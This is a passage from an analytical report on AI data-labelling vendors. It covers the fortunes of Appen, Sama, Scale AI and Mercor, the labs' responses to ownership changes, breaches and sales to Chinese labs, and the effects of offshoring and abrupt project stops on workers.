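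The recovery has continued, though mostly in China. Appen (2026) reported an underlying profit of $12.2 million for 2025 and Chinese revenue of $102.9 million, up 75%. In Appen's *H1 FY26 results* (2026), China accounted for $76.2 million of the $119.9 million the company took in during the first half of 2026. The rest of the business shrank by 27% and made an underlying loss of $4.5 million. The company's cash fell by about $15 million in those six months, to $44.7 million. Rapid growth may partly explain the fall, because the company pays wages before its customers pay.

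The third quarter was much better, with revenue of $73.9 million and an underlying profit of $10.3 million, according to Quartr's *Appen (APX) investor relations material*. Appen is clearly no longer close to running out of money, but its business outside China is still irregular. Early in 2026, its quarterly revenue there was 37% lower than a year before, which Appen (2026) attributed to the season and the nature of project work. A generative AI job that the company had expected to bring in more than $10 million was running at reduced volume.

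A vendor can survive the loss of a contract but fail to maintain the supply its other customers depended on. China accounted for about 13% of Appen's revenue in 2023 and 64% in the first half of 2026. A Western lab that relied on Appen in 2023 would find it still operating, but with much of its business now built around Chinese customers.

### Sama's earlier contracts

Sama began working for Meta in 2017. *Meta closes east African content moderation hub run by Sama* (Criddle and Murgia, 2023) describes a data-labelling contract that led to the hiring of about 1,500 people. Within two years, staff in Nairobi were also moderating content, reviewing posts and videos and removing those that broke Facebook's rules.

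Sama also labelled harmful text for OpenAI, but the work ended early, in 2022. Wikipedia's article *Sama (company)* cites a January 2023 TIME investigation, which reported that OpenAI had used the company's Kenyan workers to make ChatGPT less toxic. Their labels were a direct form of human feedback for safety, because a model needs labelled examples to learn to recognise abuse.

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would leave content moderation by March. Its moderation contract with Meta was worth $3.9 million in 2022, according to internal documents described in TIME's *Sama and Meta are co-defendants in a Kenyan lawsuit*. Sama blamed the economic climate and said it would concentrate on computer vision, the labelling of images and video for AI. Meta's spokesperson said the company respected Sama's decision. But Cori Crider of Foxglove, a legal charity that supported a former moderator's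 lawsuit against both companies, thought Meta had dropped Sama because moderators were organising for better conditions.

Sama also stopped its natural language processing work, which dealt with text, at the same time. Labs that needed people to judge or label text lost a possible supplier, even though Sama had not gone bankrupt. Vendors can leave a line of business for reasons that have little to do with any one customer, and a contract may protect the lab from this no better than it protects the vendor from losing the lab's business.

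### The bill for ending the work

Sama laid off about 200 people, roughly 3% of its staff, when it left content moderation. Letting them go proved expensive and slow. A group of 184 moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, the outsourcing firm that took over the work. Obulutsa, Ross and Potter (2023) reported in *Mediation fails between Meta and Kenyan moderators, rights group says* that the moderators accused Sama of dismissing them for organising a union and Majorel of then refusing to hire them. Sama said it had followed Kenyan law and was not withholding any pay it lawfully owed.

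The moderation work ended in March 2023. In May a Kenyan court ordered Sama to pay the moderators' April salaries and to keep paying them, as Njanja (2023) reported in *Meta content review partner Sama told by court to pay moderator*. Sama now had to pay wages for work that no longer brought in revenue. Appen could stop giving tasks to the freelancers who had worked on Google's projects, but Sama's moderators were employees, and a court could order Sama to keep paying them.

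Settlement talks collapsed in October 2023. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the moderators' case against Meta could go to trial in Kenya, according to Conflict of Laws, a legal blog. AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reports that the moderators want $1.6 billion in compensation. That is nearly $9 million for each of the 184 moderators, and about 400 times what Meta paid for a year of moderation. The courts may award far less or nothing, and Meta might have to pay most of any award. Still, a claim of that size would probably worry any bank or investor Sama approached for money.

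### Meta leaves, and Sama liquidates

Sama kept labelling data for Meta after 2023. By early 2026 its staff in Nairobi were annotating video, images and speech for the AI in Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. According to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*, some of them told two Swedish newspapers in February that the footage showed people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. Meta paused the work while it investigated, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Cuts Off 1,000 Kenyan Contractors*. It ended the contract less than two months after the newspapers published the story.

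Sama tried and failed to persuade Meta to keep the work in Nairobi. On 16 April it issued a redundancy notice covering 1,108 people, most of them assigned to the cancelled program, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama didn't disclose the contract's value. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1000 jobs after Meta ends contract* reports that the contract had supported a substantial part of Sama's Kenyan workforce.

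The parties disagree about the reason for Meta's decision. Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards. Sama replied, in a statement quoted in NDTV's *Meta fires Kenyan company whose workers revealed Ray-Ban AI glasses recorded users*, that it had consistently met them and that nobody had ever notified it of a failure. According to a BBC report carried in SigmaLive's *Meta layoffs after smart glasses explicit footage claims*, a Kenyan workers' organisation alleged that Meta was punishing the staff for speaking out, and Meta has not addressed the allegation.

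Given the timing, the newspaper stories probably contributed to the decision, but that doesn't show which account is right. Meta might have been retaliating, or it might equally have regarded the disclosure of customers' private footage as the kind of failure its standards were meant to prevent. Sama's claim that it received no warning is hard to check because neither the contract nor the correspondence is public.

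On 9 November 2026, Perrigo reported in TIME that Sama was winding down its operations and selling its assets (*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). Perrigo had seen a letter to the company's creditors in which Sama blamed lawsuits. The evidence for the liquidation is therefore one journalist's report of one document, and no detailed accounts are available to test Sama's explanation.

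The lawsuits probably weren't the whole cause. Sama had been fighting moderators in court since 2022 and had stayed in business for four years, but it began liquidating less than seven months after Meta's departure led to more than a thousand redundancies. The simplest reading is that Sama could bear the costs and risks of the lawsuits while Meta was paying it, but not afterwards. However, a costly legal development in 2026 could have produced the same sequence. Sama also had some reason to emphasise the lawsuits in a letter to creditors, because they shift blame from its dependence on one customer to other people.

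### Why only one survived

The most important difference was probably how the two companies employed people. Sama advertised secure formal jobs with medical benefits and paid leave. Those terms are better for workers, but the vendor must still pay wages when a project stops. Appen used freelancers, so the workers bore much of the immediate loss when Google left. Employing permanent staff is risky for a vendor whose customer can cancel on 30 days' notice.

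Appen also had other customers whose orders were growing. Google supplied 30% of its revenue. Innodata's largest customer supplied almost twice that share in 2025, so losing it would have left Innodata with a smaller part of its revenue. How much Sama as a whole depended on Meta is unknown. Sama had narrowed its business to labelling images and video in 2023, just as demand for work on language models was starting to grow quickly, whereas Appen's recovery came mostly from generative AI projects.

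The reason each customer gave for leaving may have mattered too. Google cited a strategic review, which did not reflect on the quality of Appen's work, so another lab could hire Appen without having to justify the choice. Meta, however, had publicly accused Sama of falling short of its standards. Even if the accusation was unfair, a potential customer would have had to weigh it, along with the lawsuits and the leaked descriptions of private footage.

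Appen, unlike Sama, could also raise money by selling shares on the stock exchange. The A$30 million it raised in November 2023 left it with much more cash when Google departed. Its October 2024 share sale probably mattered less, because Appen had already returned to underlying profit.

### Claims over pay and employment status

Appen's survival strategy depends on courts and regulators continuing to treat its workers as independent contractors. The company tells investors that it faces claims over employment status, benefits, wages and hours, and that US state agencies have sometimes awarded unemployment benefits to people it had classed as contractors, though the resulting charges have been nominal. Its contracts require workers to compensate the company if they have misrepresented their status, but a freelance rater probably couldn't afford to cover a large claim.

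Other vendors face similar claims. Workers sued Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025, alleging that each company had wrongly treated them as contractors and underpaid them. Outsiders can't tell how large a settlement or judgment either company could afford.

In 2024 Appen paid its crowd about $142 million and made an underlying profit of $3.5 million. If a ruling had raised the cost of those workers by 2.5%, through overtime or payroll taxes for instance, the profit would have disappeared. In 2025 it would have taken an increase of about 9%. Vendors could try to pass the extra cost on to labs, and they might succeed if a ruling applied to all of them at once. Claims for past work are more dangerous, because a vendor can't raise the price of a project it has already finished.

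A court might also require a vendor to treat its workers as employees from then on. This would protect the workers from some sudden losses of income and make the vendor's costs more like Sama's. The vendor would then need more cash in reserve, longer notice from its customers or higher prices to be as safe as before.

### Did any lab have to wait?

No public evidence shows that the troubles at Appen or Sama delayed an AI lab. Search Engine Journal's *Google Terminates Contract With Appen For Search Quality Raters* (2024) noted that new listings for search raters had appeared in Google's job search by 26 January 2024, six days after Appen received its notice. The listings suggest that the work was continuing elsewhere, though they don't prove that Google was replacing Appen's people. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same year Sama stopped labelling harmful text for the company.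 When Sama left content moderation in 2023, Meta promised to work with its partners so that the change would not affect its ability to review content, and Majorel took over.

This is only weak evidence that labs can lose a vendor without harm. A lab that had to postpone a model because its annotators had gone would have little reason to admit it. Google and Meta also chose the timing of the January 2024 and April 2026 terminations, so they could arrange replacements first. Appen, by contrast, learned of Google's decision on a Saturday. Neither case shows what happens when a vendor collapses without warning during a customer's project. Sama's other customers in 2026 are the most likely to have found out, but none has described the experience publicly.

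Search ratings and image labels are also among the easier kinds of work to move, so we can learn little from either case about how long a frontier lab would need to replace scarce experts.

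## What happens when rival labs stop trusting a shared vendor?

Appen and Sama each lost one large customer. A vendor can lose several at once if competing labs stop trusting it with their secrets, because what worries one lab usually worries the others. Scale AI came close to this in June 2025, when Meta bought nearly half the company. Some of Scale's customers turned to Mercor, which had a data breach nine months later. By December 2026, Mercor was also in a public dispute over its sales to Chinese AI developers.

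### What a vendor knows about a lab

Suppose a lab finds that its model gives poor advice about drug interactions. It orders 2,000 rubrics from a vendor, all for questions the model gets wrong. A rival who saw the order would learn that the lab is working on medical advice and see where its model fails. The rival could also train its own model with the rubrics, because a rubric can grade any model's answers. A batch of preference comparisons might reveal even more, since it can include replies from a model the lab hasn't released. Test questions lose their value once they leak, because a model trained on them may score well without having the ability they were meant to measure.

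A lab's instructions may be the most valuable thing its vendor holds. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) argues that competitors can copy a dataset more easily than the methods behind it, such as the rules for choosing and labelling data. A vendor needs at least some of those rules to do the work, so it usually has them in writing.

Some of this information quickly loses its value. After a lab releases a model, anyone can look for its weak points by asking it questions, so a leaked order is probably most damaging in the months before release. A good labelling method could stay useful for years.

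Each leading lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on this material, according to Hovde (2025) in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*. She warns that foreign investors in American annotation companies might gain access to valuable data and intellectual property. The same worry applies when the investor is an American competitor.

Vendors impose codenames and confidentiality agreements on workers, but these do little to restrain managers and owners, who know the customers' names, and they don't protect files that are handled carelessly. *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Scale left confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that outsiders could open. Outsiders could also edit some of the files. If those included instructions for annotators, a stranger could have changed what the annotators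 were looking for, though nobody has reported that this happened.

### Meta buys 49% of Scale AI

On 12 June 2025 Meta announced that it was investing $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake. The deal valued Scale at about $29 billion, roughly double its previous valuation. Alexandr Wang, who co-founded Scale in 2016 and was its chief executive, moved to Meta to lead its work on "superintelligence". *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he kept his seat on Scale's board and told staff he would take a few of them with him.

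Scale told nervous customers it would remain an independent business, though with deeper commercial ties to Meta. That is a fairly weak assurance about confidentiality, because an independent company can still have a director who works for a customer's competitor, and directors normally see sales figures and forecasts. Strict rules could keep individual customers' orders out of the board's papers, but outsiders cannot check whether Scale had such rules.

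The company's independence also could not change what Wang already knew. He had run it while Google and OpenAI were customers, so he presumably had a good idea of what they wanted and why. Even if a contract forbids him to tell his new colleagues, that knowledge can still influence his decisions about what Meta should work on next.

No public evidence shows that Meta obtained another lab's secrets through Scale. But when customers had to decide whether to send Scale their next order, they could not yet know whether this had happened.

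### Google and OpenAI pull back

Google, Scale's largest customer, spent $150 million with the company in 2024, about 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025. Within four days of the announcement, Reuters reported that Google planned to leave and was already talking to Scale's competitors about taking over the work. Verdict, which relayed the Reuters story, adds that Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were considering leaving too. The reporting rests on unnamed sources. Google and Microsoft declined to comment, and xAI didn't reply.

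These figures allow a rough guess at something labs almost never disclose. If Google's total spending was close to Hovde's $1 billion, its planned order from Scale was about a fifth of it. Losing a fifth of the supply would be inconvenient, but a lab that gets the other four fifths elsewhere can probably cope. (Hovde's number is a round one for the leading labs in general, so Google's true share could easily have been a tenth or a third.)

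OpenAI gave two accounts of its relationship with Scale within about a week. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, told a conference in Paris just after the deal that OpenAI would keep working with Scale. "We don't want to ice the ecosystem," she said, because acquisitions are going to happen. By 19 June, a spokesperson had confirmed that OpenAI was phasing Scale out. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) quotes the spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had begun withdrawing before Meta's investment and that Scale supplied only a small fraction of its data. Over the previous six to twelve months, OpenAI had concluded that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide.

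OpenAI's account is probably true, but it may be incomplete, since the company had an obvious reason to play down the idea that a competitor might see its secrets. Forbes and Reuters also reported that OpenAI had been reducing its work with Scale for months. Friar's remarks suggest that OpenAI had not yet decided on a complete break, or at least that she wasn't ready to announce one. Meta's purchase most likely sped up a decision that OpenAI was already making for other reasons.

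Meta's stake therefore doesn't explain all the business that Scale lost. Demand was moving from general annotators to specialists, and newer companies had built their whole business on recruiting them. Scale was also hiring people with doctorates and nursing degrees, but OpenAI apparently didn't think Scale had enough.

### Scale after the deal

On 16 July 2025, five weeks after the announcement, Scale laid off about 200 employees (14% of its staff) and 500 contractors. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, told employees that the company had expanded its generative AI capacity too quickly and that market demand had shifted. He reorganised the division from 16 teams into five. The shift in demand he described could include the loss of Google's orders.

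Unlike Sama, Scale didn't collapse. Having Meta, one of the world's richest companies, as an owner and a customer probably helped, and a spokesperson said at the time of the layoffs that Scale remained well funded. Verdict reported that Scale's self-driving car customers and the US government were also likely to stay, because they had less reason than a rival AI lab to fear Meta.

The company has since turned towards customers of that kind. In July 2026 it appointed Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as chief executive. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, interprets the appointment as a move towards selling AI to large businesses. Recent clients include the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, and the law firm Simpson Thacher. Scale was aiming for more than $1 billion of revenue in 2026, compared with $870 million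 in 2024.

On 3 December 2026 Business Insider reported that Scale had laid off members of its frontier data team, which helps AI labs train and evaluate their models. Scale confirmed the restructuring but not the number of layoffs, which a person familiar with the matter put in the dozens. A spokesperson said Scale was "continuing to invest in our frontier data business" (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*).

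Faisal says the team's customers include OpenAI and Google. If that is current, the labs either never left Scale completely or came back, but the description may be out of date. Scale's own statement mentions AI labs as customers, so it clearly still sells to some, though Meta is the only one outsiders can name with much confidence.

The layoffs also matter to labs that no longer buy from Scale, because a former vendor is a possible backup only if it keeps the people who know how to turn a lab's vague request into a usable dataset. The 2025 layoffs cut 200 employees, or 14% of staff, which implies that about 1,230 of 1,430 remained. Scale had about 1,300 full-time employees in mid-2026, so it has stayed about the same size since then, but it has moved its effort away from frontier labs.

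### Who got the business

Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told Forbes shortly after the deal that his company was seeing "a huge influx of demand" from customers leaving Scale. Foody had a commercial interest in saying so, but a person familiar with OpenAI's purchasing also told Bloomberg that the lab had come to rely more on newer suppliers such as Mercor. The Next Web reports that Mercor's annualized revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in the six months to September 2025. Scale's troubles began about halfway through that period, so they can explain only part of the growth.

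Surge AI was the other obvious choice. Palazzolo and Weinberg report in *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI* that it had already overtaken Scale without taking outside investment, and they considered Meta's deal an enormous opportunity for it. A rival lab can't own part of a vendor that has no outside investors. But that protection lasts only as long as the vendor's owners refuse to sell, and Scale's customers had just seen how quickly a vendor's ownership can change.

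None of the labs has published how it divided the work that Scale lost. Google was talking to several vendors, and OpenAI was already using many. Some of the work moved to Mercor, but nobody outside the labs can say whether it was half or a tenth.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor confirmed on 2 April 2026 that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by an attack on LiteLLM, a free software package that connects applications to AI services. Mercor's customers included Meta, which was still buying from it after paying $14.3 billion for nearly half of a competing vendor.

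Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its workers dated 25 June, is the best evidence of what happened. Mercor admits that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data, including workers' personal information. It offered the people affected two years of free credit monitoring. The letter doesn't mention material belonging to AI labs, but a company would normally write to its customers separately, so the omission is only weak evidence that no such material was taken.

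Lapsus$, an extortion gang, said it had taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that seemed to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI. Mercor would not answer specific questions about these claims (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Reports that the stolen data included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects were unconfirmed.

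Court filings and the attackers' own claims give a rough breakdown of the supposed haul:

| Material | Claimed size |
|---|---|
| Recorded interviews and identity documents | about 3,000 gigabytes |
| Source code of Mercor's platform | 939 gigabytes |
| User database | 211 gigabytes |

About 72% of the total would be interview recordings and identity documents, which are a serious matter for the workers but of little use to a rival lab. That figure offers labs little reassurance, because video files are much larger than text files. A million pages of rubrics and instructions would take up only a few gigabytes, so the most damaging material could be too small to notice in the table, or it might not be among the files at all.

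The sellers reportedly wanted $1 million for a copy, without promising not to sell it to others. That was less than Mercor paid its contractors in a day, which Kannegieter puts at more than $1.5 million in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. He thinks the data could have cost many times the asking price to produce if it covered a large share of Mercor's projects. But the low price could also mean that the sellers had mostly personal records and little that an AI lab would want. Kannegieter says that nobody outside knows how much annotated data or information about secret methods leaked.

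### Meta pauses and OpenAI stays

Meta paused all its work with Mercor within days and set no date for resuming. OpenAI said it was investigating but did not stop its projects. The Next Web, drawing on an investigation by Wired, reported that Google was also assessing its exposure and that Anthropic had made no public comment.

Meta had still not returned to Mercor by 22 July, when 茄子 repeated Wired's report of the pause. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, also wrote that month that Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach. The Information's list of the top customers Mercor was naming to potential investors around that time did not include Meta. It isn't publicly known whether Meta has returned since.

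Meta and OpenAI may have responded differently to the same breach because the thieves took Meta's material and not OpenAI's, but neither company has disclosed what it found. Or pausing work with Mercor may have been easier for Meta, which owned nearly half of Scale and could send work there. OpenAI had withdrawn from Scale the year before and had come to depend more on Mercor. If it had paused too, it would have given up a supplier it had chosen for expertise it couldn't find at Scale.

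OpenAI's decision may have been reasonable even if its secrets did leak. Leaving a vendor protects only future orders, not files already stolen, and those orders may be fairly safe at a company whose systems investigators have just searched for weaknesses. Meta might answer that a vendor whose security failed once should give some proof of improvement before it gets more secrets. Both positions are sensible, and the choice depends on how badly the lab needs the work.

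The breach hardly slowed Mercor's growth. By July, the company was claiming $2 billion in annual recurring revenue and was in talks with investors at double its previous valuation, according to *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026). Mercor lost one large customer when Meta paused its work with the company, whereas several of Scale's customers were threatening to leave at once.

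Workers also had reason to lose trust. A class action filed on 1 April alleges that Mercor's poor security exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. Experts can choose to work for another vendor, so a breach can reduce a vendor's supply of labour as well as its orders. Mercor has published nothing that shows whether this happened.

### Sales to Chinese labs

A lab might also distrust a vendor because of its other customers. According to a Forbes report from August 2026, American data-labelling companies earn roughly $500 million a year from China's six biggest AI labs. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* attributes the figure to two entrepreneurs, who told Forbes they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Those executives would know what their own companies spent but would have had to estimate the rest, so the figure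 is best treated as informed hearsay.

A size of $500 million is at least plausible. Divided equally, it comes to about $83 million per lab. That share is roughly a twelfth of what Hovde estimates each leading lab spends, and less than half of what Google had planned to spend with Scale alone.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published its own investigation on 11 November. It linked nine vendors, including Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and Invisible, to work for Chinese labs, but cautioned that the type of work and the strength of the evidence varied. Its most specific finding came from data it had reviewed, which indicated that Mercor sold training environments for software engineering to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models. Forbes had earlier described messages between Mercor and an Alibaba employee that suggested a purchase, but did not identify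 the product.

In a guide published in September, Mercor showed how much this kind of product can help. It reported that training a Qwen model on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists raised the model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks from 16.11% to 27.29%. Anyone can download and train that model, so the guide is not evidence of a sale to Alibaba, Qwen's developer.

The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge also supplied training environments to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments played a major role in improving two of the labs' models. No published contract confirms this.

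### What are the vendors selling?

A vendor that sold a Chinese lab rubrics it had made for OpenAI would be betraying a customer. If it instead sold Alibaba a standard set of accounting tasks, built at its own expense for any buyer, OpenAI would face a better-equipped competitor, but none of its secrets would be exposed. Forbes described standardised datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers, which sounds like the second case. But ChinaTalk noted that vendors may also adapt or reuse environments, and outsiders can't see how much of an adapted product came from another lab's order.

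Reselling a dataset is very profitable. Suppose a vendor spends $670,000 making a dataset and sells it for $1 million. It keeps $330,000, a margin close to Mercor's recent one. If it then sells a copy to another buyer for half the price, it doesn't have to pay the experts again, so it keeps nearly all of the $500,000, which is more than it made on the first sale. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk argues that thin margins and short customer lists make resold datasets the most profitable thing these companies sell, and that criticism alone probably won't stop them.

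Palazzolo also reports that labs have cut spending from time to time and that vendors have looked for new customers to replace the lost business, as Appen did in China. A lab that cancels orders at short notice may therefore encourage its vendor to supply its competitors.

### The dispute in December 2026

In early December, the founders of micro1 and Scale AI publicly criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers, according to a Forbes report relayed by Куликова in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Foody confirmed that Mercor has Chinese customers but said they bring in less than 1% of its revenue. He denied helping anyone copy the models of OpenAI or Anthropic.

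Before this accusation of copying, Anthropic had accused Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, and OpenAI had raised similar concerns. No published evidence shows that Mercor took part in any such copying. Its critics also have a commercial interest, since micro1 and Scale compete with Mercor for the same contracts.

Foody's figure is hard to reconcile with the $500 million estimate unless other vendors sell far more to China than Mercor does. At June's rate of $2 billion a year, 1% of Mercor's revenue would be $20 million, or 4% of the Chinese labs' estimated spending. Surge and other American vendors would have to sell them at least $480 million a year, and they may well do so. The estimate may also be too high, or some Chinese buyers may order through other companies and not appear in Mercor's count.

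Mercor's small Chinese business may grow. The company plans to open an office in Asia, partly to win customers among Chinese model developers, according to two people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

The US government could end these sales before the labs decide what to do about them. It restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but Dagher (2026) complains in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that it has largely ignored training data, and argues that existing law would allow it to act. Mercor would lose only a small share of its revenue if Foody's figure is right. A smaller vendor that relied on Chinese orders could be in serious trouble, and its American customers would then have a supply problem.

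No lab is known to have left a vendor because it sold to Chinese customers. This isn't very surprising, because American labs already accept that their vendors work for their closest competitors. Mercor's customers, for example, include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A Chinese customer adds a political problem and perhaps a legal one, but the risk that a vendor will mix up two customers' secrets already existed.

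### How fast did the labs move?

| What happened | Lab | Known response | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta bought 49% of Scale, June 2025 | Google | Reportedly planned to leave within four days | Talks with Scale's competitors |
| | OpenAI | Confirmed its withdrawal within about a week; says it began earlier | Mercor and other vendors |
| | Microsoft and xAI | Reportedly considered leaving | Unknown |
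| Breach at Mercor, March 2026 | Meta | Paused within days | Unknown |
| | OpenAI | Investigated but continued | Stayed with Mercor |
| Sales to Chinese labs, 2026 | All US labs | None known to have left | No known move |

The times in the table run only until a decision or a leak to the press. Nobody has published how long it took to finish moving the work. A lab can stop sending new orders in an afternoon, but getting a new vendor up to speed takes longer. Google may have needed months for that, and if Faisal's description of Scale's customers is current, Google hadn't completely left Scale after 18 months.

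Labs could decide so quickly because they already had other suppliers. "We work with many vendors on the data front," Friar said in Paris. Using several vendors protects a lab against losing one of them, but it has a cost in secrecy. Suppose that each vendor has a 5% chance of a serious leak in any year and that the leaks are independent. A lab with one vendor has a 5% chance of losing everything it has entrusted to that company. If it divides the work equally among five, the chance of at least one leak is

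1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

If a lab splits its work among five vendors, each leak would expose only a fifth of the material, so the expected loss is the same as with one vendor. But a lab that wants comparable judgements from all five has to give them the same instructions. Any of the five could then leak those instructions, which more than quadruples the risk to what may be the lab's most valuable secret. Anthropic has tried many different start-ups, according to researchers cited in Palazzolo's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*. That should make it easier for Anthropic to replace any one of them, but more companies have also seen something of its plans.

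Mercor became the next shared weak point, at least in part. Labs that were uneasy about Meta's stake in Scale moved work to Mercor, which none of them owned. This solved the ownership problem, but one break-in could still expose several competitors at once, because Mercor was working for Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the time of the attack. The move may even have increased that risk by giving Mercor more of the labs' secrets.

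Three of those four labs were still among Mercor's top customers in the summer of 2026. Any of them could probably stop buying within days, as Meta did. If a worse breach made all three leave in the same week, they would take their orders to the same few remaining vendors, which would have to vet thousands of experts and learn three labs' instructions at once.

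## How do offshoring and sudden project stops affect the workforce?

If three labs left a vendor in the same week, other vendors could hire its annotators. How well that worked would depend on where the annotators live, how their last project ended and how much of the job they had to relearn. Many annotators have no promise of work beyond the current batch, so some go through a smaller disruption of this kind several times a year.

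### Where the work is done

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who produce human feedback. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the American trade union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, estimates that the large models probably rely on tens of thousands of workers, but says there isn't enough public data for a worldwide figure. The estimate may already be too low, since Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

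Headcounts for a few other vendors are more certain. Stock Analysis' *Innodata Employees* (2026) lists 10,107 employees at Innodata at the end of 2025. The company earns much of its revenue from sites in the Philippines, India, Sri Lanka, Canada, Germany, Israel, the United States and Britain. Sama had more than 3,000 workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda in 2025, according to Fairwork (2025), an Oxford research project that scores employers on working conditions. Most of those jobs have probably gone now that Sama is liquidating. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, managed about 1,800 people working on Google's AI in early 2025, according to a union complaint reported by Fortune (2025).

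Wages are the most obvious reason to send work abroad. The recent pay figures are best for Kenya, Uganda and the United States:

| Workers in 2025 | Reported pay | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Sama, Nairobi (lowest salary) | 30,805 Kenyan shillings a month ($238) | about $1.38 |
| Sama, Gulu in northern Uganda (lowest salary) | 850,814 Ugandan shillings a month ($247) | about $1.42 |
| Sama, Kampala (lowest salary) | 918,482 Ugandan shillings a month ($266) | about $1.54 |
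| US part-time employees (survey median) | by the hour | $14.60 |
| US independent contractors (survey median) | by the hour | $20.50 |
| US full-time employees (survey median) | by the hour | $21.00 |

The African hourly figures come from Fairwork's list of Sama's minimum salaries and assume a 40-hour week. The American figures are medians from the union's survey. Comparing minimums with medians somewhat overstates the pay gap for similar work, but the gap is still very large.

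NVIDIA's preference dataset required about 160,000 judgements. If each took ten minutes, the work would take about 27,000 hours, and wages would come to $37,000 at Sama's minimum rate in Nairobi or about $405,000 at $15 an hour, the median across the whole American survey. The difference would be negligible for a lab that spends $1 billion a year on data, but it could be most of the profit for a vendor bidding for the contract. Muldoon and colleagues found that small differences in cost can move this kind of work from one side of the world to the other, which leaves suppliers little room to pay more.

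Labs also need workers who speak languages that few Americans speak well. Nairobi is ten or eleven hours ahead of San Francisco, so a lab can send out a batch of tasks at the end of its day and have some results by the next morning.

Neither advantage helps much with a question about American tax law. As labs have turned to expert criteria, they have sent more of the work to professionals in the countries where their paying customers are. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and people with full-time jobs who do this work in the evenings. Even with more expert work in rich countries, not all annotation there is well paid, as the $14.60 in the table shows.

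### Several countries, several sets of problems

A vendor with offices in Manila, Nairobi and Toronto can keep working through a flood or a power cut in one of them, and can offer more languages than a vendor with one office. Big technology companies also spread their work across vendors. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinationals, linked Amazon to 18 suppliers of data work, and Google and Microsoft to 15 each.

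Spreading work across several sites gives limited protection. If one of three equal sites closes, each of the other two must take on 50% more work. That requires spare staff who already know the project, and a vendor with thin margins is unlikely to pay people to wait. A site chosen for its language is even harder to replace, because annotators in Manila can't take over the Swahili work from Nairobi.

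Vendors also face different courts and politics in each new country. A Kenyan court ordered Sama to keep paying moderators after their work had ended. In 2025 Kenya's parliament was considering a bill that could limit outsourcing companies' liability for breaches of labour and human rights, and 35 workers had gone to court to challenge it. A vendor's legal risk there could fall if the bill passes, then rise again a year later if a judge overturns it. Local payment services can fail too, and freelancers who can't collect their wages will probably stop working.

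Workers in richer countries face these risks too. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google's search results in Missouri for the vendor Telus, earned $14 an hour when the union interviewed him. He expected to lose his job when the state's minimum wage rose to $15. Cutting his job because of a higher wage would be the same kind of decision that moves work between countries.

### Remotasks leaves Kenya

Scale AI's subsidiary Remotasks ran a website where people signed up for small jobs, such as labelling images, writing copy and training AI models. In March 2024, Remotasks cut off workers in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan, according to a Rest of World report cited by Gold.

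Kenyan workers began sharing a company email on the evening of Tuesday 12 March 2024 announcing that Remotasks was "discontinuing operations in your current location effective March 8, 2024" (Kenyans.co.ke, *Remotasks Website Suddenly Goes Offline Sparking Fears Among Kenyans*, 2024). The closing date had passed four days earlier, though some people may have received the message sooner. *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (Musau, 2024) reported that the site was down in Kenya by the morning of 13 March and that it had been popular there with young people who were unemployed or badly paid.

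Okinyi (2024) says in *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* that Remotasks shut thousands of accounts in African countries. Okinyi had worked for both Remotasks and Sama, and he interviewed others who had lost their accounts. His interviews are good evidence of how the closure affected those people, but not of how many of Scale's customers noticed it.

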